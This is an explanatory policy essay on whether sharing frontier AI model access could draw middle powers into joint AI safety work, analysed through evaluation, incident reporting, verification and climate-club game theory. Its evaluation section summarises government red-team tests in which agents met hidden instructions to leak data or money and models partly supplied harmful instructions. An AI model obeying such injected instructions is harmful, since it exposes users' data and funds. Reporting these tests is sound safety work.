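# Benefit sharing and model access as incentives for middle powers to join international AI safety research

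## The proposed bargain and its parties

Benefit sharing, in AI policy, means deliberate efforts to widen international access to the economic and social benefits of AI. One reason for governments and companies to attempt it is that a share of the benefits might persuade countries to join international work on AI safety. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that shared access could draw states into a governance regime, though they marked this as one of their more speculative ideas.

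The bargain is roughly that countries without a leading AI developer contribute evaluators, researchers, money or their influence over the chip supply chain to a joint safety programme, in which several governments together fund, staff or direct work on testing AI models and making them safer. These countries also accept rules, such as how to protect a model from theft. In return, the countries and companies that build the leading models give them computing power, training, cash or access to those models. The arrangement differs from development aid because each side's contribution depends on the other's.

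### Frontier states and middle powers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reports that the 28 governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 used a similar definition, applying "frontier" to any highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The Bletchley Declaration, which they signed there, specifies models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, instead uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model on which developers build other systems) trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a comparison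 with the best models, provided someone can estimate the figure for companies that don't publish it. But the threshold doesn't change as the technology improves, so a developer can exceed it and still be far behind the best.

Frontier states are the countries whose companies build the most advanced AI models. In late 2026, these are mainly the United States and China. In *Capability club*, the European Council on Foreign Relations counted 73 cutting-edge models from the two countries in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. It put the two countries' combined share of global supercomputing capacity at around 90%.

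Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" covers. Here it means a country with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight but no frontier model of its own. That is close to the definition Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Earlier writers on AI had reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the US and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth test, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on AI providers in the sample. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals from the Astralis Foundation, gives an open-ended list of richer members: Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. Astralis is looking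 for countries with leverage. Kenya has less leverage than the Netherlands but may have more to gain from a share of the benefits, so an offer that attracts one could fail to attract the other.

France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates sit near the boundary between middle powers and frontier states. In January 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) named all three as homes of companies that were pursuing frontier capabilities and might one day make their countries frontier states. Eighteen months later, Schwab and colleagues still counted all three as middle powers. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below California's training-compute threshold. The Canadian government wants to change this. Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety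 declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, quoted Prime Minister Mark Carney as saying, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else", and reported a federal investment of $1.6 billion in Cohere in autumn 2026.

Countries like these can both seek access to models and be asked to provide it. Other members might ask France to open Mistral's models to joint testing while France asks for access to American ones. A government with a domestic developer can also threaten, with some plausibility, to build its own models instead of joining. That makes its participation harder to secure but probably more valuable, since it has domestic AI development it could restrain.

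### Why these countries have to bargain

A government that hosts an AI developer can license it, tax it or send inspectors. Middle powers, as Schwab and colleagues put it, must govern models that companies beyond their reach have built elsewhere. Their laws so far reflect this. Across the twenty jurisdictions, as of July 2026, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Several have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

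The EU is the exception, but its example is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite a sceptic, Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international instrument can bind a US government intent on controlling its own AI development. They reply that nobody had yet mapped in enough detail what middle powers have enacted to settle the matter. Even so, a country that cannot compel a foreign company to give it access to a model will have to offer something in return.

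Some middle powers have a lot to offer. Astralis lists places in the chip supply chain, independent evaluators, neutral parties who could verify an agreement between rivals, talent, capital and markets. The chip supply chain is the most concrete of these. Dennis and colleagues point out that some of its stages depend on a single company, such as the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips. They also note that Washington has had to coordinate its restrictions on chip exports to China with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most middle powers have nothing comparable and would bring people and markets, which frontier states value but could more easily do without.

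The European Council on Foreign Relations sees two ways for a middle power to obtain frontier AI. It can accept dependence on the US or China, or it can build its own models, which would probably cost more than any one middle power could afford. A joint safety programme that offers participants benefits is an attempt to improve the terms of dependence. Whether it can do so depends on what frontier states hope to gain from sharing.

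### Three routes and three motives

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, classify benefit sharing by what is shared and by the reasons for sharing it.

A frontier state or company can share the benefits of AI in three ways. First, it can share the computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods used to develop AI. Several governments could, for example, fund a common pool of computers, much as European states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN. Second, it can share access to finished systems through an application such as ChatGPT, a programming interface that lets other software send queries to a model, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Third, it can share money through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global fund. Under one proposal, the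 Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold.

The motives are also three:

- **Inclusive growth.** Left to the market, AI's gains may reach poorer countries late or thinly.
- **Technological self-determination.** A country should be able to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue control from outside.
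- **Geopolitical aims.** Frontier states may share in order to win partners, open markets or bring other countries into agreements on AI.

Dennis and colleagues framed the first two around low- and middle-income countries, so inclusive growth fits India or Kenya much better than Germany or Japan. Self-determination also applies to richer countries, as Carney's remark suggests.

Routes and motives don't correspond one to one. In a blog summary with the same title as the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis judge that sharing resources does most for self-determination, because recipients learn to build things, but that it also spreads the means of making dangerous systems. They write that sharing access may be the most practical route, though it needs guards against misuse. Sharing money lets recipients spend it as they like but gives them little part in developing the technology.

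Getting countries to join safety work is a geopolitical aim, and it poses a standard collective action problem. All states may be better off if all of them follow common safety standards, but any single state may prefer to stay out, especially if it fears that the standards will hold back its own AI industry. If access to models depends on joining, states have more reason to join. Dennis and colleagues add that a government that trusts a promise of shared benefits has less reason to race ahead with a risky programme of its own.

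Frontier states may also share AI for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as gaining votes in international bodies, customers for their companies or help in denying chips to a rival. On 15 November 2026 the US and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the UAE, signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (Anews, 2026) reports that the declaration also sets up working groups on AI adoption. If access to American models comes to depend on membership of groups like this, Washington will have used that access to win cooperation on supply chains when it could have used it to encourage safety research. Middle powers that already have access will have less reason to join safety research in return for it.

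The safety incentive conflicts more sharply with self-determination. Suppose a country runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign model that it received for joining a programme. The provider can threaten to withdraw the model, which would leave the country worse off than if it had never relied on it. Even without threats, the conditions of access may constrain the country. Dennis and colleagues mention bans on developing competing models and requirements to use the provider's own cloud. They also describe a more cynical tactic, in which a frontier state restricts something the market would have supplied anyway and then offers to relax the restriction as a concession. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier state may regard the recipient's dependence as an advantage.

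The two aims can still be compatible. A programme that trains a country's own evaluators, for example, leaves it with skills that no provider can take back. But a government concerned for its independence will resent some conditions that have a real safety purpose, such as outside monitoring of how it uses shared computing power. Each condition therefore needs its own justification. Monitoring may be necessary if the shared computers could train a dangerous model, but it's hard to see how an exclusive cloud contract would improve safety.

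Sharing these benefits could also undo some of the safety gains the bargain is meant to produce. Wider access to powerful AI models and computing creates more opportunities for misuse, and Dennis and colleagues accept that the added harm could in some cases outweigh the benefits. They also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which leads the follower to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

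### Research access and use access

"Access" covers two permissions. Research access is permission to examine a model for safety purposes, from sending it test queries to studying its internal workings. A government tester with research access might try to get a model to plan a cyberattack on a water company's network and record which methods succeed. Use access is permission to use a model for practical tasks, such as when a hospital clerk has it summarise patients' notes.

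Ho and colleagues assigned model access and benefit sharing to separate institutions. Their AI Safety Project would give leading researchers models and computing power for safety work, while their Frontier AI Collaborative would spread the technology to countries that lack it. They thought companies might refuse to give the Project adequate access to their models. They also expected the Collaborative to have difficulty distributing a technology that has dangerous uses, often to places without the infrastructure to benefit from it.

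Access to use a model and access to test it overlap at the most basic level, since anyone with a subscription can send test queries. But a subscriber can't inspect the model's parameters or switch off its safeguards, and a testing agreement doesn't entitle a country's banks to use the model for cyber defence.

Middle powers have asked for access both to use frontier models and to research them. The European Council on Foreign Relations puts guaranteed access first because the models can improve productivity and protection against cyberattacks. The leaders who signed a joint call for control of frontier models in September 2026 asked that independent evaluators get enough access to assess the risks, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

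The access a middle power is offered depends on the risks and benefits to the giver. Companies already sell subscriptions, so a country that wants to study a model in depth may be offered a discount on using it instead. Deep study could expose trade secrets, or the model itself, to theft. With the most capable models, a country may be allowed to study a model but not to use it. A company gains from having outside experts look for flaws before release, while its home government may worry about who will use the model afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, helped probe the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that British users were not exempt when Washington ordered the company in June to suspend access for all foreign nationals.

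### Who has to agree

The company has to agree because it owns the model and usually runs it on machines it controls. It also decides where to offer the service. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria.

The company's home government can overrule a decision to share. American officials had long restricted exports of advanced chips, and the June order extended the practice to models. National Law Review, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. A company can therefore keep a promise to a foreign ministry only if its own government allows it. A government, in turn, may permit an export but be unable to make the company offer good terms.

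The receiving government must accept and implement the conditions. It may need to change its procurement rules, vet the staff who will handle a model, or explain to its parliament why foreign inspectors are looking at a national data centre.

Some of these consents can be obtained without the most important one. In November 2026 several governments and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. Its opening line calls for AI that is both safe and "widely available to all". The US and Chinese governments did not sign, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

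Open-weight models are a partial exception. The developer, and any government with power over it, must still allow the release, but once people have downloaded the parameters, nobody can realistically recall them. That appeals to a country that fears being cut off, but it also prevents the developer from making continued use conditional on joining a safety programme.

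## Deciding what the joint safety programme will do

A government can't judge an offer of model access until it knows what it would have to do in return. Lending a few linguists for a month to check translated test questions is a small commitment, and a modest reward would be enough. Opening a national data centre to foreign inspectors is a much larger one. The task also determines how much access a participant needs to do its share of the work, before any reward is added.

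Four kinds of joint work are the main candidates: testing models together, research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), reporting incidents, and verifying that the parties to an agreement keep it. They differ in what a participant might learn that the others would rather keep to themselves. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers:

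- The research could advance the most powerful AI capabilities for everyone.
- It could help one participant catch up with another.
- It could expose national secrets. A study of how well AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It could give a participant the chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software.

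Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and writing common protocols carry less of this risk than shared infrastructure or shared evaluation. Their paper concerns rivals, chiefly the US and China. A middle power allied to a frontier state poses less of a threat, so it can probably be shown more, although a secret is easier to steal when ten governments hold it than when two do. The paper also assesses only the risks of each area, not which would do the most good.

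### Shared evaluation

Evaluation means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Governments have more experience with joint evaluation than with any other joint safety work, mostly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US, each represented by an AI safety institute or a similar public body. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content at its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the American standards agency NIST.

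The network took its present name, which drops the word "safety", in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American member, a centre within NIST, has also changed its name, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

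The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 that tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages. Members learned from these early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to *International joint testing exercise* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Two governments that test the same model in slightly different ways may therefore disagree about whether it is safe.

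The second test, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work outside English. The members translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some prompts asked for help with crimes, privacy breaches or theft of intellectual property, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore's institute ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and annotators who spoke each language then checked its judgements. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, though generally within 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.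 Most languages had only a few annotators, and the results come from a single run, so small differences between languages are not reliable.

In July 2025 the members moved on to agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led one on hacking. The first strand set 156 tasks in each language. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. In others, the material the agent would read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. On average across languages, a larger, closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks, and a smaller, open-weight model passed 23 percent.

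These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. The scoring counted some botched but harmless tasks as failures, and in English the agents did not complete about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The two judge models were also unreliable, with average disagreement with human markers of about 23 and 28 percent, according to UK AISI. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which is a good reason to include people who speak those languages.

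For the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models through standard exercises while varying the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The models had run into bugs in the test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. UK AISI thinks more capable models would probably have worked around the bugs. Such bugs matter in safety testing because they can make a dangerous model look harmless.

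Countries without frontier models did useful work in the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and France contributed tasks in which agents meet hidden instructions. Most of the models were open-weight, so members could run them without a developer's permission, but not all members did. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every member's documented role and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so poverty can't be the whole explanation, and the records don't show whether either country chose its role.

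A country that writes questions for someone else's test can't repeat the test when the next model comes out, and it doesn't decide what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues therefore want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand of work. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, African researchers who designed a project but didn't control its computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Giving researchers that control can be cheap when the models are small and open. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that controlled both the design and the resources, needed only about 20 hours of time on advanced AI chips for one study. For a country like Kenya, leading a strand could be a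 benefit of joining as well as a duty, and it would cost the other members very little.

The network's members have since begun to agree on methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the principles they agreed on after meeting in San Diego, including that evaluators should state their aims in advance, publish methods that others can repeat and consider different languages and cultures. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers the choice of tests, comparability between evaluations and ways of drawing out a model's full abilities (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Smaller groups can also work together, as Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) did when they jointly tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new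 employee.

Frontier states also benefit from this work. NIST noted that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of its centre's efforts. If other countries adopt American testing methods, American developers will face fewer incompatible tests abroad.

So far the joint tests have mostly covered subjects that governments can share without much danger. Going further is harder, according to Bucknall and colleagues, because the elicitation techniques evaluators use to find out the worst a model can do, such as telling it to reason step by step, can also make the model more capable. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons also involve secrets. Canada's institute, in a post that accompanied the July guidance, argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive weapons and hacking data. A programme that tests only for leaked passwords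 and weak safeguards in Farsi can admit almost anyone, but its members won't learn much about the dangers that worry them most. To test for weapons knowledge, a programme will have to vet its staff, secure its facilities and negotiate deeper access to models.

### Alignment research

Middle powers can contribute researchers, money and computing power to alignment research. Much of the work is theoretical or uses open-weight models, so a university in Toronto or Seoul can start without permission from a frontier developer. Researchers don't yet know how far results from smaller models apply to the most capable ones, so they will eventually want to test those results on the most capable models directly.

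UK AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a middle power organising such work. It opened in July 2025 with about £15 million for researchers worldwide and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which supplied cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. Companies that build or host frontier models were contributing to a research fund run by a middle power, which is a modest version of the proposed bargain. However, grants and cloud credits don't give researchers any right to examine a frontier model.

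It is easier for countries to choose research priorities together than to fund the research together. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the US, China and elsewhere to write the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. The Astralis Foundation cites it as an example of a middle power making AI development safer. The document shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on a list of problems, but it doesn't oblige any government to fund work on them.

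Alignment research also has a drawback that better tests mostly avoid. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and so speed up the competition. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, improving both performance and safety. They see less danger in joint tests of systems that monitor a model for signs of misbehaviour. A programme with nervous members could begin with these tests and leave new training methods until later.

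### Incident reporting

Any country that uses AI can contribute to incident reporting, because its hospitals, banks and police will see failures that the developer never hears about. It can do this without access to the model, but it needs the same definition of "incident" as its partners, rules about who must tell whom, and information from the companies.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing databases rely on news articles and so miss incidents that nobody has made public. They consider common reporting standards relatively safe to develop with a rival, because this mostly means writing down what all sides already know. The main risk is that a government or company will shape the standard to suit itself. They cite Chinese firms' success in promoting favourable standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but regard such misuse as the exception.

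Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) proposes also using the testing network for crisis response, with shared threat information and support for cross-border teams. It cites as a precedent a 2017 computer worm that disrupted hospitals across England and hit over 200,000 computers worldwide before a young researcher found a way to switch it off. That case suggests that the skill needed to stop an attack may turn up anywhere. Chatham House acknowledges that the network is not designed for political action, so its members would have to give it a new mandate and probably new staff.

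If governments have to report AI-enabled attacks to a common centre, they can reasonably ask for early warnings in return. Most governments could not examine Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, when the company restricted it to a dozen partners and some 40 other organisations because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Warnings take few resources to provide, and the centre can withhold at least the confidential ones from countries that don't report.

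### Verification

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, for example that a data centre has used no more computing power than an agreement allows. Inspectors need access to buildings, chips and records, but often not to the model itself. Middle powers could provide inspectors whom both rivals trust, or host trials of new verification methods. Countries that make chips or chip-making equipment could help design hardware that records how it has been used.

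Bucknall and colleagues rate research in this area as comparatively safe because much of it confirms what a party has already declared. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory using certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. Inspections can still reveal a site's security arrangements, and a dishonest partner could build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

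The verification methods aren't ready, however. Hardware that can reliably report its own use is at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified don't yet work for language models. There is also nothing to inspect until the US and China accept limits on frontier development. Chatham House reported in June 2026 that the two had agreed to reopen talks on AI safety, but that is far short of a treaty with numerical limits. For now, joint verification work means research, and a country that hosts it takes the risk that the two governments won't want the results.

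### What governments have asked for and promised

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, and the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 show how much of this agenda governments support. The Call consists of requests, while the Declaration contains commitments but in places only "recognises" that something would be valuable, without obliging anyone to do it.

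| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Asks companies for mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified evaluators to assess risks | Commits signatories to a common framework for evaluation and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Alignment research | No specific request | No commitment to fund any; lists misalignment among the risks that the framework should cover |
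| Incident reporting | Asks governments to coordinate shared reporting of serious incidents | Commits signatories to information sharing and early warning; recognises the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Verification | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable it | Calls for urgent results, but none of its three main commitments covers it |
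| Countries in all regions | Asks governments to ensure access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Recognises that existing networks can help make evaluation methods and results more accessible |

Neither text promises any country the use of a frontier model. The Call goes further on access because it asks for scientific capacity and expertise, which let a government run its own tests, whereas access to methods and results only lets it read about or copy tests run by others. The Call also urges governments to address AI's risks without widening the gap between countries in access to its benefits, but it doesn't say who would pay for the capacity.

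The Declaration, as published by Government.nl, has no budget and no deadlines. Developers make firm commitments to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down. Their promise to support independent evaluators is weaker because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and has to be consistent with existing practices. A company that already lets one government's institute test its models could cite that arrangement when turning down everyone else.

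The most useful offer for a country outside the testing network is a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. Kenya already belongs to the network, but Ghana doesn't, and a repository would save Ghana from inventing its own tests. But it would give countries no incentive to join a programme, because anyone could consult it without joining. The same is true of most of what the network publishes. To attract members, a programme will have to offer something only members get, such as a place on the team that runs the tests.

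### Should middle powers do this work at all?

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* builds on his doubts about the EU's AI Act to argue that middle powers can't steer frontier development in the US and China, and that safety advocates who tell them to try are wasting scarce people and money. If a European rule becomes very burdensome, a developer can ask Washington for help escaping it. Regulators in Brussels once had more room to act because technical rules attracted little attention until companies had already adapted to them. AI and the foreign regulation of American companies are now both prominent political issues, so Leicht expects resistance to come earlier each time.

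He also thinks the attempt does damage, because campaigners in the US have to fend off the charge that they want to import European regulation, and campaigners in middle powers lose their governments' trust when they propose using national leverage for a global cause. He thinks the middle-power campaigners should work on resilience at home, through defences against AI-enabled crime and attacks and economic policies for a country whose workers lose income to American AI companies that it can't easily tax.

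Leicht criticises foreign regulation, UN declarations and plans to coerce Washington. A programme that frontier states join because they gain from it is a different proposal, and we can learn little about whether it would work from his evidence on the EU's AI Act. His argument applies if the programme's real purpose is to slow or redirect American developers, since they could leave as soon as it started to succeed.

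The best reply is that some of the resilience work Leicht wants, such as evaluation, can depend on access to frontier models. UK AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, when very few organisations could use it, and published results on the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks. Knowing how well a model can break into computers helps a government decide which systems to repair first. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute and that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. But Britain had agreements with the developers and an experienced institute, and a country with neither can't count on the same access.

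Neutrality is a more speculative asset. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in an AI-related cyber crisis. Singapore has already got American and Chinese scientists to write a document together. A neutral host might be able to do something similar with the two governments, but only if they want a deal.

Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he thinks using it would be economic suicide. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed adviser at a meeting in Ottawa who sounded almost as doubtful. The adviser said that if Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and concluded that Canada needed a coalition. Another participant claimed that staff at the leading American companies wanted middle powers to step up,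 but this is second-hand and anonymous and shouldn't count for much. The supply chain can also be useful without threats, because a government that would never cut off chip exports might still let its engineers help design hardware for verification.

The disagreement is also less absolute than Leicht's essay suggests. Astralis, which lists him as an adviser, is offering about $10 million for work on middle powers, including both building leverage and using it to make AI safer. The designers of a joint programme could accept most of his criticism and still go ahead by prioritising tasks that help participants even if no frontier developer changes course. Tests in a country's own languages and warnings of AI-enabled attacks meet that condition. Verification research does not, because its main benefit depends on an agreement between the United States and China, so it is better suited to a few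 countries with the right engineers or a reputation for neutrality than to the whole membership.

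## Working out whether a country gains by joining

Most of what a joint safety programme produces will reach countries that never join it, so a finance ministry asked to pay for the programme may suggest waiting for the results instead. Model access could still give countries a reason to join, because a provider can refuse it to non-members.

### Why countries leave the work to others

Published safety research is a public good. One country can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can keep it from a country that contributed nothing. If Singapore publishes a better way to catch an AI agent leaking passwords, Brazil's central bank can use it immediately. Brazil may gain even if it does nothing, because an American developer may use the method to fix a model that Brazilians rely on.

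Free-riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to its cost. Countries that free-ride usually still do something, but only as much as their own benefit justifies. In the simplest model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), each country weighs the cost of cutting carbon emissions against only its own share of the avoided damage. Ten countries of equal size would each count a tenth of the benefit and set a carbon price a tenth of the efficient one. With the actual sizes of economies, the average price would be about 12 percent of the efficient one. The shortfall for safety research is probably smaller, because the country doing the research keeps some of the benefit in the form of trained staff and tests in the national language.

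Companies face the same problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI developers to a carmaker whose faulty brakes can hurt pedestrians as well as drivers. Because pedestrians don't buy the car, the carmaker has too little reason to spend money on protecting them. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a party that cooperates when others don't, small gains from exploiting others' cooperation, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. Members-only access mainly reduces the gains from exploitation, since a country that relied on others' research without joining wouldn't get the access.

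A programme could instead reserve the research for members, but that would defeat much of its purpose. An unsafe model running in a non-member country can still help criminals attack a member's hospitals. Apart from dangerous findings, such as weapons data, it is better to publish the research and withhold something else from non-members.

### An illustration with ten countries

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Ten identical countries are considering a joint programme. A country that joins bears a burden of 5, which covers staff, money and the inconvenience of the rules. Its work then gives a benefit of 1 to each of the ten countries, including itself, whether or not they have joined.

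A country that joins alone pays 5, receives 1 and so loses 4. If all ten join, each pays 5, receives 10 and gains 5. But once nine countries have joined, the tenth would gain 5 by joining and 9 by staying out. Joining always costs a country 5 and returns 1 to it, so it is 4 better off staying out however many others join. Each country therefore stays out, and all ten end up with nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if they all cooperated.

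Now suppose that members also receive access to a frontier model, and outsiders don't. Joining becomes worthwhile if the access is worth at least 4 to a country, because the country's own work already returns 1 of the 5 it costs. A country must expect to do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it, a condition called the participation constraint.

### Why signing a treaty is not enough

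If the ten governments signed a treaty committing them all, instead of relying on a reward, it would have to be self-enforcing, because no court can force a sovereign state to stay in. A treaty is self-enforcing if it meets two conditions: no member would gain by leaving, and the members together couldn't do better by renegotiating it. Barrett (1994) studied such environmental agreements in two models, one of them with countries that deal with each other repeatedly. In both, the agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, used a game with the same structure as the illustration and proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, that limit can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to at least 200.

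Such a limit arises in the illustration if the members agree to continue only while each of them comes out ahead. With six members, each contributes 5 and receives 6, for a gain of 1. None of them leaves, because the other five would only break even and would stop, and the leaver would lose its gain. But a seventh member could leave knowing that the other six would continue, and its gain would rise from 2 to 6. Membership therefore settles at six, and the four countries outside receive 6 each without contributing. Some treaties set a minimum number of members partly to exploit this effect.

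Six out of ten may be optimistic, because countries in the illustration can only join fully or stay out. In Nordhaus's model, countries can adjust how much they do, and stable groups of identical countries have only two or three members. Each new member raises the effort required of every member, so a country avoids more effort by leaving. If one leaves, the others cut back only a little, so it keeps most of the benefit. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach about a fifth of the efficient carbon price. Governments can also adjust research budgets, so a safety programme that relied on goodwill might end up with closer to two members than six.

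A treaty can have many members and still achieve little. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and do both while asking for substantial cuts. The UN's framework convention on climate change had nearly every country as a party and perfect compliance, but it didn't require any of them to reduce emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required some countries to reduce theirs, but the United States stayed out, and Canada ratified it but was 30 percentage points above its target in 2005. An AI safety declaration without a budget is similarly easy to join and comply with.

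Barrett's example of an agreement that works is the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the US put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO's panels ruled against them. The US kept the tariffs, so the EU prepared to tax politically sensitive US goods such as Florida citrus, as WTO rules allowed. With an election less than a year away, President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Neither side ever considered leaving the WTO. Barrett attributes this to the low trade barriers that members enjoy and could deny to outsiders. In a safety programme, model access would have to be the benefit that keeps countries from leaving.

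### Clubs and their assumptions

Nordhaus calls an arrangement like this a club, meaning a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something like a public good. He sets four conditions for a successful club: there must be such a good to share, each member must be better off even after paying its dues, members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member should want to leave.

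His proposed Climate Club would have its members keep a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested it in a model of 15 regions, each of which joined only if membership served its own economic interest. No region joined without a tariff, but every region accepted a carbon price of $25 a ton when the tariff was 2 percent or more. In one example, all the other high-income countries have joined at that price and the US is deciding whether to follow. Joining would leave the US $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off if non-members faced a 4 percent tariff.

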